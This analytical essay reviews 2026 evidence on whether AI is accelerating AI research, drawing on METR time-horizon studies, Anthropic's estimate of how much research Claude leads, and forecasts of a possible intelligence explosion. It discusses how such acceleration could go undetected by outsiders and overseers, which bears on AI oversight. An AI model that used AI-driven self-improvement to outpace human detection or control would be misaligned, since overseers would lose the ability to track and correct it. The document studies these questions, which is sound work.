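METR's latest results fit this division. Its tests had shown time horizons doubling about every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they found some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse at work that requires judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

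Anthropic has had better results with research decisions. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Making a decision within an existing project is probably easier than designing a useful evaluation from scratch.

A time horizon measures what an AI can do, but not how many copies a company can run or what they cost. It can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to 30. The best models are now far above that range, so this can't explain their recent progress.

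Errors in the human times don't seem to explain it either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for these errors changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. More skilled people may have timed the harder tasks, but this remains untested. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and time horizons have grown even faster than METR reports.

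It is more doubtful whether the results carry over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from test scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts one kind of test score into another. But if narrow abilities were improving faster than broad ones, we would expect the gap to widen.

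Even a perfectly measured trend can fail to reveal a change in its causes. If chip supply grew more slowly while automated researchers contributed more, time horizons might keep doubling at the same rate until the feedback loop of AI improving AI was strong enough to accelerate by itself.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

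By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

Of the published figures, this one comes closest to measuring the share of tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli had to estimate from time horizons. The predicted gain in research output depends heavily on which level counts as doing a task. With Tadepalli's central numbers, AI that can do 26% of the tasks can raise output at most 2.2-fold, while AI that can do 90% can raise it about 370-fold.

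The index could also jump when research has hardly changed. If Claude takes on slightly more of the work in many categories, those categories may all move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. And because Claude rates its own work, the index could move when Claude starts judging that work differently, even if its role stays the same.

The index also gave no warning of the first change in trend. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, when Claude still led almost none of the research. Either Claude was already helping a lot without leading, or something other than AI caused the change.

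Anthropic also counted more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. The count roughly indicates how much AI labour the company uses, but not how much that labour is worth.

### A jump or an acceleration?

The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models at well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

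Anthropic's version of the capabilities index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

The index measures what finished models can do, not how much more productive researchers have become. Cotra (2026) tried to estimate the productivity increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, that speedup requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas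 sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

Others convert the figures differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of progress, while Anthropic had suggested they would need to work about 40 times as fast. A 1% increase in labour productivity would therefore speed up progress by about 0.43% on Redwood's guess and 0.19% on Anthropic's. This disagreement is proportionally larger than the gap between 9% and 15% in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

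Cotra adds that a tenfold gain is like giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If Cotra is right, a model that represents AI only as additional staff would already underestimate AI's contribution. But Cotra inferred the tenfold gain from an assumed formula, and nobody has measured it reliably.

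A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. A much better model can speed up research once even if the feedback loop is weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress can look like a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate before and after, if one considers only Anthropic's public models. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this interpretation.

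They don't rule out a mixture of a jump and faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. In both versions the pace increases only once. Evidence of a continuing acceleration would require at least one more increase, preferably in a period when the growth of chips and staff did not also speed up.

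Such a change takes months to notice. The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. Two months after the change, a new model would therefore score only about 2.3 points above the old trend. That is little more than the 1.6 to 1.7 point difference between what dprkay takes to be versions of the same model.

### What outsiders could have known

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Both are even harder if companies keep their best models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most useful research systems for their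 own use. The most common reasons were that releasing a system would help competitors and that serving customers takes chips away from research.

One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might buy as much research as $1 million in researchers' pay. A company that believed this would have good reason to run many more AI researchers, and outsiders might not find out until its next model appeared.

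Most participants also expected AI to become very good at coding first and then at AI research. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. These are beliefs about what AI will be able to do, from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had already worked on related subjects. Still, Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit the path the participants described.

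Forecasts of the speed were less accurate. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies' public statements should have led people to expect more.

But those statements weren't always clear. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed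 Anthropic's early warning threshold.
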